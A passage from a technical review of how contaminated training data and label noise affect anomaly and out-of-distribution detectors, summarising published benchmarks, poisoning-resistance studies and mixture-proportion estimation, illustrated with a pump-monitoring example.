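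NOODLE also did best on two image collections with human labeling mistakes. Its FPR95 was 25.3% on Animal-10N, against 29.3% for the best alternative, and 36.5% on CIFAR-100, against 43.2%. With the worst human labels for CIFAR-10, NOODLE has the best result in the main text, 27.9%. But a simpler method, which only replaces the standard loss with a more robust one, averages 25.6% across the supplement's results for each image collection. The main text lists that method at 34.5%, apparently by mistake. Al Azad and Ibrahim also report NOODLE's best variant in their main tables, which makes it look somewhat better than an engineer who had to choose a variant in advance should expect.

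Mao, Peng and Gu offer the clearest example of a method that improves both accuracy and detection. It gives every training example two weights, one for the recorded label and one for the network's own prediction. In many other methods the two weights must add up to a fixed total, but here both can be low if neither source is reliable. The method sets each weight by testing whether learning from that source would reduce the error on 1,000 examples with clean labels.

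With 20% of CIFAR-100 labels wrong, the method had the highest accuracy, 81.6%, and an AUROC of 74.8%, compared with 66.1% for the next best. With 50% wrong, LongReMix was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The detection tests used only artificial label errors. To use the method, a factory would need technicians to check the 1,000 clean examples.

### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement persists because papers on noisy labels usually report only accuracy, while papers on detectors usually use models trained on clean labels. Mao and colleagues want researchers to report both accuracy and detection for every noise-robust learner. *Mitigating Label Noise using Prompt-Based Hyperbolic Meta-Learning in Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2024) already sets a task that requires both, in which a model trained on noisy labels must classify the known classes accurately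 and give low confidence to classes absent from its training data.

Each learner would also need a result on clean labels, to separate the damage done by the noise from that done by the learner. Several runs would show whether a gap of a few points exceeds the normal variation between runs. The tests should also include feature distances as well as energy. Mao and colleagues say that a few other detectors they tried, including the Mahalanobis score, did no better than energy, but they leave a full comparison to later work. If RRL's features still separate unfamiliar images well from familiar ones, an engineer could keep the accurate classifier and change only the score.

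The test labels need checking too. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 images in ImageNet's validation set, about 1.3% of its 50,000, that belong to none of its classes. A standard benchmark counts these images as familiar, so a detector that correctly flags them is charged with false alarms. FPR95 allows a detector to flag 5% of familiar images, and flagging all 655 would use up about a quarter of that allowance.

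Results on real labeling mistakes matter most because artificial mistakes can exaggerate or hide the problem. If the same learners were best at both accuracy and detection across several datasets with real mistakes, an engineer could reasonably choose a learner by its accuracy. Food-101N partly fits that pattern, but Animal-10N doesn't. For now, the pump's engineer should test the detector directly on faults that technicians have confirmed, even if the classifier's accuracy has hardly changed.

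## How much harm unfamiliar examples in the normal pool do

Whether the pump's engineer can safely ignore a small share of faulty hours in the normal pool depends on the detector. In recent experiments, contamination of about 1% made some widely used detectors nearly useless and barely affected others. Several of the worst affected had been among the most accurate on clean data, so an engineer who compares detectors only on clean data can easily choose one that performs badly on contaminated data.

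### Eleven detectors on water-treatment data

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested eleven detectors on SWaT, a benchmark of readings from a water-treatment testbed during normal operation and during attacks. Their version has 449,919 records of 44 measurements each, and 12% of the records come from attacks.

The researchers corrupted the normal pool in three ways. Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records, as might happen if somebody merged the wrong files. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record. Feature noise adds small random errors to some of the normal records. The number of corrupted records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the size of the clean pool. They set every threshold on clean, labelled validation data and measured every result on clean test data,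 so any drop in performance comes from the training pool alone.

Their main measure is F1, which balances precision (the share of flagged records that are attacks) against recall (the share of attack records that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that flagged every record in this test would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 12% and an F1 of 0.22.

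| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean pool | Attack records missed, clean pool | Largest F1 loss in any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with that around 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Spread of the angles to ten neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
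| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one record | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the pool | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | What the main directions of variation leave out | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram scores | How rare each measurement is by itself | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
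| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance from the large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Random splits needed to separate the record | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a robust estimate of the centre | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

At 1% random injection, F1 fell from 0.876 to 0.398 for the local outlier factor and from 0.848 to 0.335 for nearest neighbours. The angle-based detector fell from 0.874 to 0.305, not far above the score for flagging everything. The sequence autoencoder, the best detector on clean data, fell from 0.881 to 0.440 but no further at higher rates. The ordinary autoencoder fell gradually, to 0.566 at 10%. PCA, the one-class SVM, histogram scores and isolation forest never fell by more than 0.068.

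These losses might be larger in a factory. The researchers used labelled attacks to choose a new threshold that gave each contaminated detector its best F1, and an engineer who had no confirmed examples of faults couldn't do that.

### Why neighbours matter more than percentages

The nearest-neighbour detector scores a record by its distance to the fifth-nearest record in the pool. If the pool is clean, an attack record's fifth-nearest neighbour is a normal record some distance away. But five records from the same attack can make that distance tiny, even if the pool also contains many thousands of normal records.

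A contamination rate of 1% can easily supply those five. This detector trained on a sample of 50,000 records, about 500 of which would be attack records if the sample matched the full pool. SWaT has 54,621 attack records, so the sample would contain about one in every 110 of them, or about nine from an attack lasting 1,000 records. The local outlier factor uses 20 neighbours, so only a longer attack, or several similar ones, would have the same effect.

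The stable detectors summarise the whole pool more coarsely. Each tree in the isolation forest draws only 256 records, so at 1% contamination it gets two or three attack records, and a few random splits still separate them from the rest. The histogram detector divides each measurement into ten ranges. If a range was empty before, the injected records can raise its share to about 1%, which is still small compared with a range that holds 30%. PCA fits a few directions to the variation across the whole pool, and 1% of the records contribute little to that variation unless they lie very far out.

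The researchers' random split of the data probably exaggerates the harm. They assigned individual records to training and test sets at random, so neighbouring moments of one attack could end up in both, and an injected record was often almost a copy of a test record. For the sequence autoencoder, the normal data stayed in time order, but the injected records came from the same random split and could include records from its own test period. The result is relevant to the pump because a worn bearing produces many hours of similar data. However, a second worn bearing would probably resemble the first less closely than one second of an attack resembles the next.

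Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but the errors were very small. The errors added to each measurement had a standard deviation 15% as large as the measurement's own, which widened the spread of the altered records by only about 1%. This gives little evidence of how the detectors would handle a sensor that consistently reads too high, or faults that affect several sensors together.

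### The price of a stable detector

Contamination did not worsen isolation forest's performance, but the method missed 42% of attack records even when its training data was clean, compared with 14% for the local outlier factor. The choice between them depends partly on how likely contamination is.

Suppose the pool is either clean or contaminated in the same way as in the 1% random-injection test, and the engineer cares about average F1. On a clean pool, the local outlier factor scores 0.063 higher than PCA, but contamination lowers its score by 0.478 and PCA's by at most 0.045. PCA is therefore the better choice if the chance of contamination is above about 14%. Isolation forest scores lower than PCA on a clean pool, so it beats the local outlier factor only if that chance is above 30%.

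Results at a single threshold can obscure part of this tradeoff. Isolation forest's F1 and recall on clean data imply that about 98% of the records it flagged were attacks. An operator who can accept more false alarms could lower the threshold to catch more attacks, though F1 would fall.

The same pattern appears across many kinds of data. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) compared detectors on 47 datasets, first with clean pools and then with pools that were about 12% contaminated on average. The table shows average AUROC. COPOD and ECOD score a record by how extreme its individual measurements are.

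| Detector | Clean pools | Contaminated pools |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 85.1% | 73.9% |
| Local outlier factor | 82.9% | 65.4% |
| Isolation forest | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Histogram scores | 77.4% | 74.4% |
| PCA | 76.7% | 72.5% |
| One-class SVM | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| COPOD | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| ECOD | 74.2% | 73.9% |

Among the existing detectors, nearest neighbours scored best on clean pools and isolation forest scored best on contaminated ones. But the two conditions used different test sets, and two weaker detectors scored about ten points higher with contaminated pools than with clean ones. Small differences in the table may therefore not be caused by contamination.

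Bershtman and Cohen's own detector also uses nearest neighbours, but measures distance in the features of a network pre-trained on tables. They varied the number of neighbours, which tests the explanation above. On contaminated pools, averaging over 50 neighbours instead of 5 raised AUROC from 76.9% to 79.7%, because a few similar contaminants then affect the average less. On clean pools, the same change lowered AUROC from 86.0% to 85.2%. An engineer who prefers a neighbour-based detector can therefore get some protection from contamination by using more neighbours, with a small loss on clean pools.

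### Network traffic

Neural detectors vary just as much. In *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024) trained six of them on network traffic containing 0%, 5%, 8% and 12% attack records, and repeated each test 20 times. The table shows the average F1 score, in percent, for five of the six detectors on an old benchmark, KDDCUP, and a newer one, CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

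| Detector | KDDCUP: 0%, 5%, 12% contamination | CSE-CIC-IDS2018: 0%, 5%, 12% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| DAGMM | 93.8, 76.3, 40.7 | 41.7, 30.4, 15.9 |
| Autoencoder | 93.8, 82.7, 69.9 | 60.2, 42.2, 23.4 |
| NeuTraL AD | 93.7, 91.1, 81.7 | 61.7, 49.1, 24.8 |
| DUAD | 96.8, 95.1, 91.3 | 57.3, 52.7, 43.3 |
| DSEBM | 96.7, 93.7, 92.5 | 32.9, 32.5, 31.8 |

DAGMM, which combines an autoencoder with a mixture of bell curves, lost more than half its F1 on KDDCUP. Nkashama and colleagues suggest that the attack records distort its density estimate and push normal records into low-density regions. DUAD repeatedly clusters the pool during training and keeps the tightest clusters, which removes some of the contaminants.

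DSEBM, which scores records with a learned energy function, lost only about one point on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 when its training data was contaminated. It had performed badly there even with clean data, so the small loss is weak evidence that it tolerates contamination.

The harm also depends on the dataset. In KDDCUP, attacks are easy to distinguish from normal traffic, while in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 some attacks overlap with it. Nkashama and colleagues modified an autoencoder to keep the internal codes of its training records close to a common centre. At 12% contamination, the modified version lost 1.4 points on KDDCUP and 21 points on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They warn that results on KDDCUP, the older benchmark, can mislead engineers about current networks.

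### Trucks and servers

Donné and colleagues tested how contamination affects monitors of machine health, using records of faults in Scania trucks and readings from a group of servers. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision at every level of recall. The table shows how much AUPRC changed from its value at the lowest contamination rate they tested, which was 1.7% for the trucks and 4.5% for the servers.

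| Detector | Trucks: 3.3%, 6.4%, 45.9% contamination | Servers: 8.3%, 28.4%, 61.2% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | −5.5%, −21.0%, −55.4% | −16.0%, −26.9%, −29.3% |
| One-class SVM | −3.5%, −12.4%, −69.1% | −8.6%, −37.7%, −47.4% |
| Isolation forest | +1.0%, −0.8%, −14.3% | −6.2%, −32.8%, −49.5% |

Isolation forest was again stable on the truck data at moderate contamination rates, but on the server data it lost more performance than the autoencoder once contamination reached 28%. Its stability on the water data therefore doesn't carry over to every dataset. The one-class SVM, which was also stable on the water data, lost a lot of performance on both the truck and server data.

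Part of the loss may come from having less data, because Donné and colleagues raised the contamination rate by removing normal records and keeping all the abnormal ones. They removed about three quarters of the normal records to reach 6.4% on the trucks, and about 98% to reach 45.9%.

The harm also varied from server to server. Donné and colleagues divided the average distance between normal records by the average distance between abnormal ones, which gives a higher number when the abnormal records cluster together. The autoencoder's performance fell more on servers whose abnormal records were scattered, but the correlation was only 0.40, so this measure explains about 16% of the variation. The researchers suggest that scattered anomalies distort the model of normal running more broadly, while a tight cluster has only a local effect. A local effect is still dangerous for the pump if the next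 fault falls in the same place.

### Whether a small rate is safe to ignore

Neither study measured the harm from the first 1% of contamination. Nkashama and colleagues went straight from 0% to 5%, and Donné and colleagues had no clean pool to compare with. The gradual losses they found therefore don't contradict the sudden collapse on the water data. In the test on digits and letters by Li and colleagues, described earlier, 1% contamination also cut a detector's AUROC from 100% to 78%.

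Most other studies also start at higher contamination rates. Patra and Ben Taieb report that earlier work typically covers rates from 0% to 20%. Das and Bhuyan found that most detectors got noticeably worse on industrial images between 5% and 20%, especially PatchCore and PaDiM, which compare an image's features with those of normal images. *Serial-OE* (2025) found that every method got worse on machine sounds, and that the steepest decline was in one that trained a separate model for each machine. Models that learned from several machines declined less, perhaps because contaminated recordings from one machine had less influence on them.

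*IMPACT* (2026) reports more harm as contamination of time series rises from 2% to 10%, and attributes it to test anomalies that resemble the contaminants. The paper's own method, which tries to find the contaminants and use them as examples of what to flag, performed better on two datasets as contamination rose. However, the researchers took the contaminants from the test anomalies, so the normal pool contained examples of what the method had to detect in the test.

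When contamination is accidental, the percentage of bad hours in the pool is a poor guide by itself. The engineer also needs to know whether the bad hours resemble one another, whether the same fault is likely to happen again, and how many similar records it takes to change the detector's answer. If the pump's log may contain a few dozen hours from one worn bearing, a detector that relies on five neighbours is a bad choice, even if those hours are well under 1% of the pool.

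### When somebody chooses the bad records

An attacker might need only five suitable records in a pool of 50,000 (0.01%) to hide a fault from the nearest-neighbour detector. An expert who inspected 500 records at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* therefore measures a detector's vulnerability by the smallest number of poisoned records that an attacker is likely to need, and estimates this number for the local outlier factor, the one-class SVM and a clustering method.

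The ranking of detectors can change as well. PCA was one of the most stable detectors on the water data, but early poisoning research targeted it. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) showed that poisoned training data could shift a PCA-based detector's model of normal network traffic, so that it missed later attacks. They also developed a defence.

The two results are compatible. *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks* (2018) explains that an outlier's influence on PCA's main directions grows with the square of its distance, so a record ten times as far out has a hundred times the influence. Ozbek and colleagues didn't choose records for their effect on PCA. They also rescaled the measurements to a range of roughly 0 to 1, which probably limited the influence of any single record, though an attacker might not face that limit.

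In the water data, adding the attack records closest to the average normal record did less harm at low rates to most of the fragile detectors than adding records at random. This doesn't show that targeted contamination is milder, because that selection rule ignores how each detector works, and a record near the overall average can still be far from the attacks in the test. Ozbek and colleagues state that they didn't test the worst that a capable attacker could do, so the stability of isolation forest and histogram scores is evidence only about accidental contamination.

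### Detectors that keep retraining

Some industrial monitors retrain regularly because normal operation changes over time. This gives an attacker repeated chances to influence the pool. If the detector accepts a slightly unusual record and then learns from it, the boundary of normal can move a little, and the detector can then accept a record slightly further out.

The possible harm depends on how much of the data the attacker controls. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), a survey, describes an analysis by Kloft and Laskov of a detector that measures distance from the centre of its normal records. In their analysis, an attacker who supplies more than a certain share of the traffic can push the centre towards the planned attack. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits on what an attacker can achieve with full or partial control of the training data. These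 limits are more useful against sabotage than an average loss from random contamination, because they account for an attacker who makes the best possible choices.

Experiments on industrial plants have given mixed results. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that a retraining autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the SWaT water dataset. The paper suggested that detectors in physical plants might be more robust than those that examine images or malware.

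Later work weakened that hope. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) studied how to generate poisoned data for neural detectors that retrain during operation. A longer study, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), demonstrated two effective methods on synthetic data, testbed data and a simulated chemical plant. It also found that a plant under active control is difficult to poison, because its controllers respond to changes and an attacker who manipulates the process may not get the readings they planned. One detector withstood one set of attacks in the earlier work, but these later results show that such resistance isn't a general property of industrial detectors.

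Retraining the pump's detector each year on accepted hours carries the same risk, and a saboteur can plan the sequence.

### What defences have achieved

Robust training methods that remove or discount unusual records can help against accidental contamination. On the trucks, a method that repeatedly removes the highest-scoring records and retrains had an AUPRC 8.5% above its starting level even at 45.9% contamination. In Bershtman and Cohen's detector, giving less weight to isolated records raised AUROC by 2.8 points on contaminated pools.

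An attacker who knows about such a defence can design records that look ordinary. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reviews earlier work, including poisoning methods that evade a filter which removes 15% of the training points. In another attack it describes, on a tool that groups malicious programs into families, poisoning 5% of the data merged all 40 groups into one. These attacks targeted a classifier and a clustering tool, not detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but the filter has the same weakness in both settings because it removes unusual records and the attacker can avoid supplying them.

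Testing the model on clean data doesn't solve the problem either. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack in which somebody adds examples of an unknown class to the training data, labeled as a known one. For the pump, these could be hours recorded during a new fault but labeled "normal load". The model can still score well on every known class, because a clean test set contains no examples of the unknown one. The attack needs no special mark on later inputs, so a careless technician could cause the same failure by accident.

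The proposed defence needs only the trained model and a few clean examples of each known class (30 in the experiments). It searches for an artificial input that the model confidently assigns to a known class, even though the input's internal features don't resemble those of any known class. A clean model should have few such inputs, so finding one suggests that the model has learned something beyond the known classes. The search also produces a picture of what that might be.

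Other attacks do use a mark. In *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) found that detection could look normal on clean tests and still fail on inputs with the attacker's mark, even after they applied existing defences.

Warren (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, proves that poisoning that achieves its purpose must leave evidence a defender can use to detect it. The proof relies on Warren's own mathematical definition of a poisoning attack, so the engineer would still need to know whether a real attack on the pump fits that definition. Warren also acknowledges that some assumption about how poison affects a model may be unavoidable.

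Restricting access to the data avoids some of these difficulties, because an attacker who can't add or alter records can't choose what the detector learns from. Ozbek and colleagues recommend using controls to protect the integrity of training data and testing how each detector responds to contamination. For the pump, those controls would have to cover the sensors and maintenance log as well as the stored records, since a saboteur who can make a worn pump's readings look routine doesn't need to edit the files.

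## Whether corruption can be told apart from rare legitimate data

Methods that remove or discount unusual records assume that the unusual records are the bad ones. Suppose a company collects 10,000 road photographs for a driving system, and 500 of them show roads at night. If the system will drive only by day, the night photographs are contamination, and a detector trained on them will give no warning when it gets dark. If the system will also drive at night, they are the detector's only examples of a condition it must accept. The photographs are the same in both cases, so the company can't determine from them alone whether to delete the 500.

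### Many contamination rates fit the same data

A verified sample of familiar inputs helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Write H for the distribution of familiar inputs, G for the contaminants and F for the pool:

F = (1 − k)G + kH

Here k is the familiar share of the pool, so the contamination rate is 1 − k. Suppose the company can sample from F and H but has no separate sample of G. Estimating k from these two samples is called *mixture proportion estimation*. Without further assumptions nobody can do it, because k is not *identifiable*, meaning that several values of k fit the data exactly. For any δ between 0 and k,

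F = (1 − k + δ)G′ + (k − δ)H, where G′ = [(1 − k)G + δH] / (1 − k + δ)

This moves a share δ of the pool from the familiar side to the contaminated side and leaves F unchanged.

If the driving system is for daytime only, H covers daytime images, G covers night images, and k is 95%. Setting δ to 10% gives a contamination rate of 15%, with contaminants that are one-third night images and two-thirds ordinary daytime ones. This could easily be true, because somebody may have added 1,000 daytime photographs from another project that look just like the company's own. More data from F and H wouldn't rule it out. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (Jain, White and colleagues, 2016) proves that every value of k up to some maximum fits equally well.

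Blanchard, Lee and Scott pointed out this problem in 2010. Their method for ranking inputs works without k, but a cleaning method that deletes a fixed share of the pool needs it.

### The assumption that restores an answer

Dividing the density of the pool by the density of familiar inputs gives

f(x)/h(x) = k + (1 − k) · g(x)/h(x)

The left side can never be less than k. If contaminants are practically absent from some part of the familiar range, g(x)/h(x) gets arbitrarily close to zero there, and the smallest value of the left side is k. Blanchard, Lee and Scott then call G *irreducible* with respect to H, meaning that G is not itself a mixture containing some H. The alternative G′ does contain H, so assuming irreducibility excludes it and leaves one answer.

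The worn bearing satisfies the assumption. Healthy readings follow N(0, 1) and worn ones N(6, 0.5²), so worn readings almost never occur near 0. The pool's density there is 98% of the healthy density, which gives the correct contamination rate of 2%. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, consider the assumption reasonable for many classification problems. For example, some handwritten digits are too clear to be mistaken for any other digit.

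Irreducibility fails when the contaminants cover everything that familiar inputs cover. Suppose 10% of the pump's records come from a loose sensor whose readings have the right average but twice the normal spread, N(0, 2²). The density of these readings is at least half the healthy density everywhere, and exactly half at 0. The smallest value of f(x)/h(x) is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and an estimator would give 5% contamination instead of 10%. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula, in which the estimate of k is too high by (1 − k)β, where β is the smallest value of g(x)/h(x).

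This error is less harmful to a detector than it looks. Half of the loose sensor's readings look healthy, and the other half are more widely spread. The healthy-looking half doesn't widen the range that the detector accepts, and the estimate counts the other half. The error matters more to somebody deciding how many sensors to replace.

A more serious difficulty, as Yao and colleagues point out, is that nobody can check the assumption without a sample of the contaminants. Estimators therefore report the largest k that fits the data, which gives the lowest possible contamination rate. In the driving example, they would report 5% and exclude the 15% explanation by convention, without any evidence against it.

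### When both samples are contaminated

The verified sample may contain mistakes too. Scott, Blanchard and Handy worked out this case in 2013, and Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues extended the theory in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2016). They wanted to tell neutrons from gamma rays in nuclear measurements, where pure samples are very hard to get because the reactions that release neutrons also release gamma rays.

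Let P₀ and P₁ be the true distributions of healthy and faulty hours. The engineer has two samples, each contaminated with the other kind:

S₀ = (1 − a)P₀ + aP₁ and S₁ = (1 − b)P₁ + bP₀

The theory requires a + b to be less than 1, and P₀ and P₁ to be *mutually irreducible*, so that neither contains any of the other. The engineer then estimates u, the largest share of S₁ that fits inside S₀, and v, the largest share of S₀ that fits inside S₁. The contamination rates follow:

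a = u(1 − v)/(1 − uv) and b = v(1 − u)/(1 − uv)

Suppose a worn bearing accounts for 1% of the hours just after the pump's overhaul and 2% of later hours. At a reading of 6, the first sample has half the density of the second, so u is 0.5. At a reading of 0, the second sample has 98/99 of the density of the first, so v is about 0.99. The formulas give a = 1% and b = 98%, which are both correct, even though the engineer had no pure sample of either normal or worn-bearing readings.

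The assumption of mutual irreducibility excludes the case of the night photographs, however. Suppose the driving system is meant to work at night, and 5% of its familiar images show night roads. The second sample holds images that reviewers rejected as too dark, and these look like any other night photographs. Then u is 5% and v is 0, so the method estimates that 5% of the familiar sample is contaminated, and its "clean" version of the familiar data contains no night images.

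Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues call this solution *maximal denoising*, because it assumes as much contamination as the samples allow and makes the two classes as different as possible. They also prove that a rule must give this solution if it has certain natural properties: it works for any two different samples, treats them symmetrically, changes its estimates smoothly as the contamination changes, and recovers the same two classes after slightly more mixing. No general-purpose rule with these properties can therefore save the night images, so the company has to add information about its own task.

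### Estimators for when irreducibility fails

Yao and colleagues tried to reduce the error without outside information. Their method, *regrouping*, copies the 10% of the pool that looks most familiar into the familiar sample, then runs an ordinary estimator. On nine real datasets, this lowered the average error of all five estimators they tested. The best estimator's error fell from 11.6 to 10.0 percentage points, which is still far too large to distinguish 2% contamination from none.

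Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, prove that regrouping, as its inventors implemented it, gives too low a value of k when irreducibility does hold. Their own method requires some outside knowledge. If s is the highest probability, anywhere in some region A, that a record from the pool is familiar, then

k = s × (smallest value of f(x)/h(x) in A)

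For the loose sensor, a technician could inspect hours with readings near 0 and find that 94.7% came from a working sensor. Then k = 0.947 × 0.95, or about 90%, which is the correct value. In practice, the method needs only an upper limit on these probabilities, and setting that limit too high does not make the underlying error larger than before.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated gamma-ray measurements, where background radiation covers all the energies that the source emits. The method reduced one estimator's average error from 4.5 to 1.3 percentage points, while regrouping raised it to 11.7.

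Many factories have no verified sample. *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Perini, Bürkner and Klami, 2022) estimates the contamination rate of an unlabelled pool by running several detectors on it and grouping records with similar scores. The method assumes that each group is either entirely normal or entirely anomalous, and that the groups with the most extreme scores are the most likely to be anomalous. The user must also supply the probabilities that the data contains no anomalies and that it contains more than 15%. Night photographs would probably form one high-scoring group, so the method would tend to count them as contamination even if the company wanted them.

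### What a wrong rate does

Suppose the driving system must work at night, and its pool consists of 9,400 day images, 500 night images and 100 images from a broken camera. A cleaning method deletes the highest-scoring images, up to the corruption rate the company assumes. The table shows the case where the broken camera's images score highest, followed by the night images.

| Assumed contamination rate | Broken-camera images left | Night images left |
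|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 500 |
| 1% (correct) | 0 | 500 |
| 5% | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

If the company deletes only 0.5% of the images, the detector can still learn to accept images from a broken camera. If it deletes 10%, the detector never sees a night road and will probably raise false alarms every evening. The operator may then loosen the threshold, which causes misses by day as well. If the company trains its classifier on the same cleaned pool, the car will also be worse at recognising pedestrians after dark. Even the correct rate, 1%, works only if the broken camera's images score highest. If night images score higher, the company deletes 100 of them and keeps all the bad ones.

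Published tests suggest that a moderately wrong estimate of the contamination rate does little harm on average. In *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) varied both the true and the assumed rate on CIFAR-10. When the assumed rate was off by five percentage points, the standard version of their method lost at most 1.4% in performance, and it always did better than training with no protection. Larger errors can reduce performance more, as they did when Lee and colleagues assumed 10% contamination in a clean pool.

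In *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2024), Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues expected wrong contamination rates to harm isolation forest, the local outlier factor and the one-class support vector machine. But accuracy held up on most of their six datasets, and sometimes it improved. All three detectors got worse on a dataset of credit-card fraud, and isolation forest also got worse on one of network traffic. Masakuna and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

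Averages like these are weak evidence about rare legitimate cases. If 5% of familiar images show night roads, they get only 5% of the weight in the overall AUROC. A detector whose AUROC on night images fell from 98% to 50% would lose 2.4 points overall. FPR95 might not reflect the problem at all, because the night images could make up the entire 5% of familiar images that the detector is allowed to flag.

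### Rare products and minority groups

*TailedCore* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss on rare cases separately. The researchers trained each detector on photographs of 15 kinds of industrial product, without labels for the product type. Six kinds kept all their images, and the other nine had only four each. The researchers then added images of defective products until these made up 10% of the training set. They assumed that the rare products' images were all normal, so the contamination affected only the common products.

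PatchCore stores a varied selection of small image patches and flags new images that contain a patch unlike any of them. SoftPatch does much the same but first deletes the 15% of patches that look most like outliers. The table shows each detector's average AUROC for finding defects.

| Detector | Rare products | Common products | All products |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 92.2% | 71.2% | 83.8% |
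| SoftPatch | 67.7% | 97.5% | 79.6% |
| TailedCore | 95.8% | 95.3% | 95.7% |

SoftPatch's filtering solved the contamination problem for common products, but it deleted most of the rare products' patches along with the defects. When SoftPatch had only one image of each rare product, its AUROC on those products fell to 60.7%. Jung and colleagues found the same pattern on a second collection of industrial images.

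Their own detector, TailedCore, avoids most of this loss by also averaging the features over each whole image. This average mostly reflects the kind of product and is little affected by a scratch. TailedCore uses the averages to estimate how many similar images the pool contains, and it puts the patches of rare products back after filtering. In their tests, it missed only 0.1% of the rare products' images and mistook about 5% of the defective images for rare products.

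This works because the contaminants were small defects on common products, while the rare legitimate images showed different products. The night photographs don't have that structure. TailedCore would probably treat them as a rare kind of image and keep them, even if the company wanted a daytime system. If somebody had added four photographs of a product to the pool by mistake, it would tend to keep those too.

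Detectors can also mistake people in minority groups for outliers. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) argues that detectors tend to learn the majority's habits as normal behaviour, so they may flag members of minorities much more often. *FairOD* (2020) reports that a minority group's outlier scores rose as the difference in size between the groups grew. It also points out that flagging the minority too often harms everyone else, because if inspectors can follow up only a limited number of alarms, extra checks on the minority mean fewer checks on the majority.

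Filtering doesn't inevitably harm minority groups. *Picket* (2020), which describes a filter for corrupted tables, compares majority and minority groups in two demographic datasets. The gap in "opportunity" was below 0.05 for most sensitive attributes. Opportunity presumably means the chance that a good record survives the filter. If so, a filter with a gap that small could still delete 2% of the majority's good records and nearly 7% of the minority's.

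### Information that settles the question

A verified clean sample separates corruption from rare legitimate data only for the conditions it contains. If the driving company verifies only daytime images, every estimator will count night images as contamination, but the same pool will look clean if 5% of the verified images show night roads. Choosing the verified images at random can still miss very rare conditions. A condition that makes up 0.5% of familiar driving has a 37% chance of being absent from 200 random images, so the company should deliberately look for images of rare conditions.

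Sanderson and Scott show how to estimate each condition's share of the pool using a separate verified sample of that condition. Suppose the company has samples of day, night and rain, and estimates that these make up 90%, 5% and 3% of the pool. The remaining 2% is something else, which the company can investigate. The method requires every condition, including the unknown one, to have some images that couldn't belong to any other.

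Expert labels help when the expert can see something that the detector can't. A technician who opens the pump can tell a worn bearing from an hour of unusual but healthy operation, which is why Label-Trim requires a person's judgement before deleting anything. A few labels can also help estimate the contamination rate. *Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints* (2023) uses 40 labels to estimate rates between 1% and 45% on two image collections, and most of the estimates are accurate within their margins of error. The error increases somewhat with the true rate, and at low rates it is small enough for latent outlier exposure to tolerate.

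An expert can confirm that a photograph shows a road at night, but whether the system should accept it depends on the conditions in which the company intends the system to operate. The company needs to write down those conditions before anybody cleans the data. In automated driving, engineers call this statement the operational design domain. If it includes night driving, the company should keep the 500 images and collect more. If it doesn't, the company should remove them from the normal pool and use them to test whether the detector flags night images.

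For gradual changes, the statement must include a number. A bearing has no natural point at which it stops being healthy, so the pump's engineer has to decide how much wear is acceptable, for example by setting a limit on vibration. Hours above the limit then count as contamination and the rest as familiar, regardless of how common either is.

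## Whether the evidence extends to kinds of input never seen before

Most experiments on contaminated pools take the bad training records and the test cases from the same source. Lai and colleagues did this when they tested MAW, and Ozbek and colleagues drew both from one set of attacks on the SWaT water-treatment testbed. *IMPACT* moved some of its test anomalies into the training data. Such experiments measure how much worse a detector becomes at catching the kind of fault that got into its pool. The pump's engineer also needs to know whether the detector still catches other faults, including ones nobody has recorded.

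### One fault in the pool, another in the test

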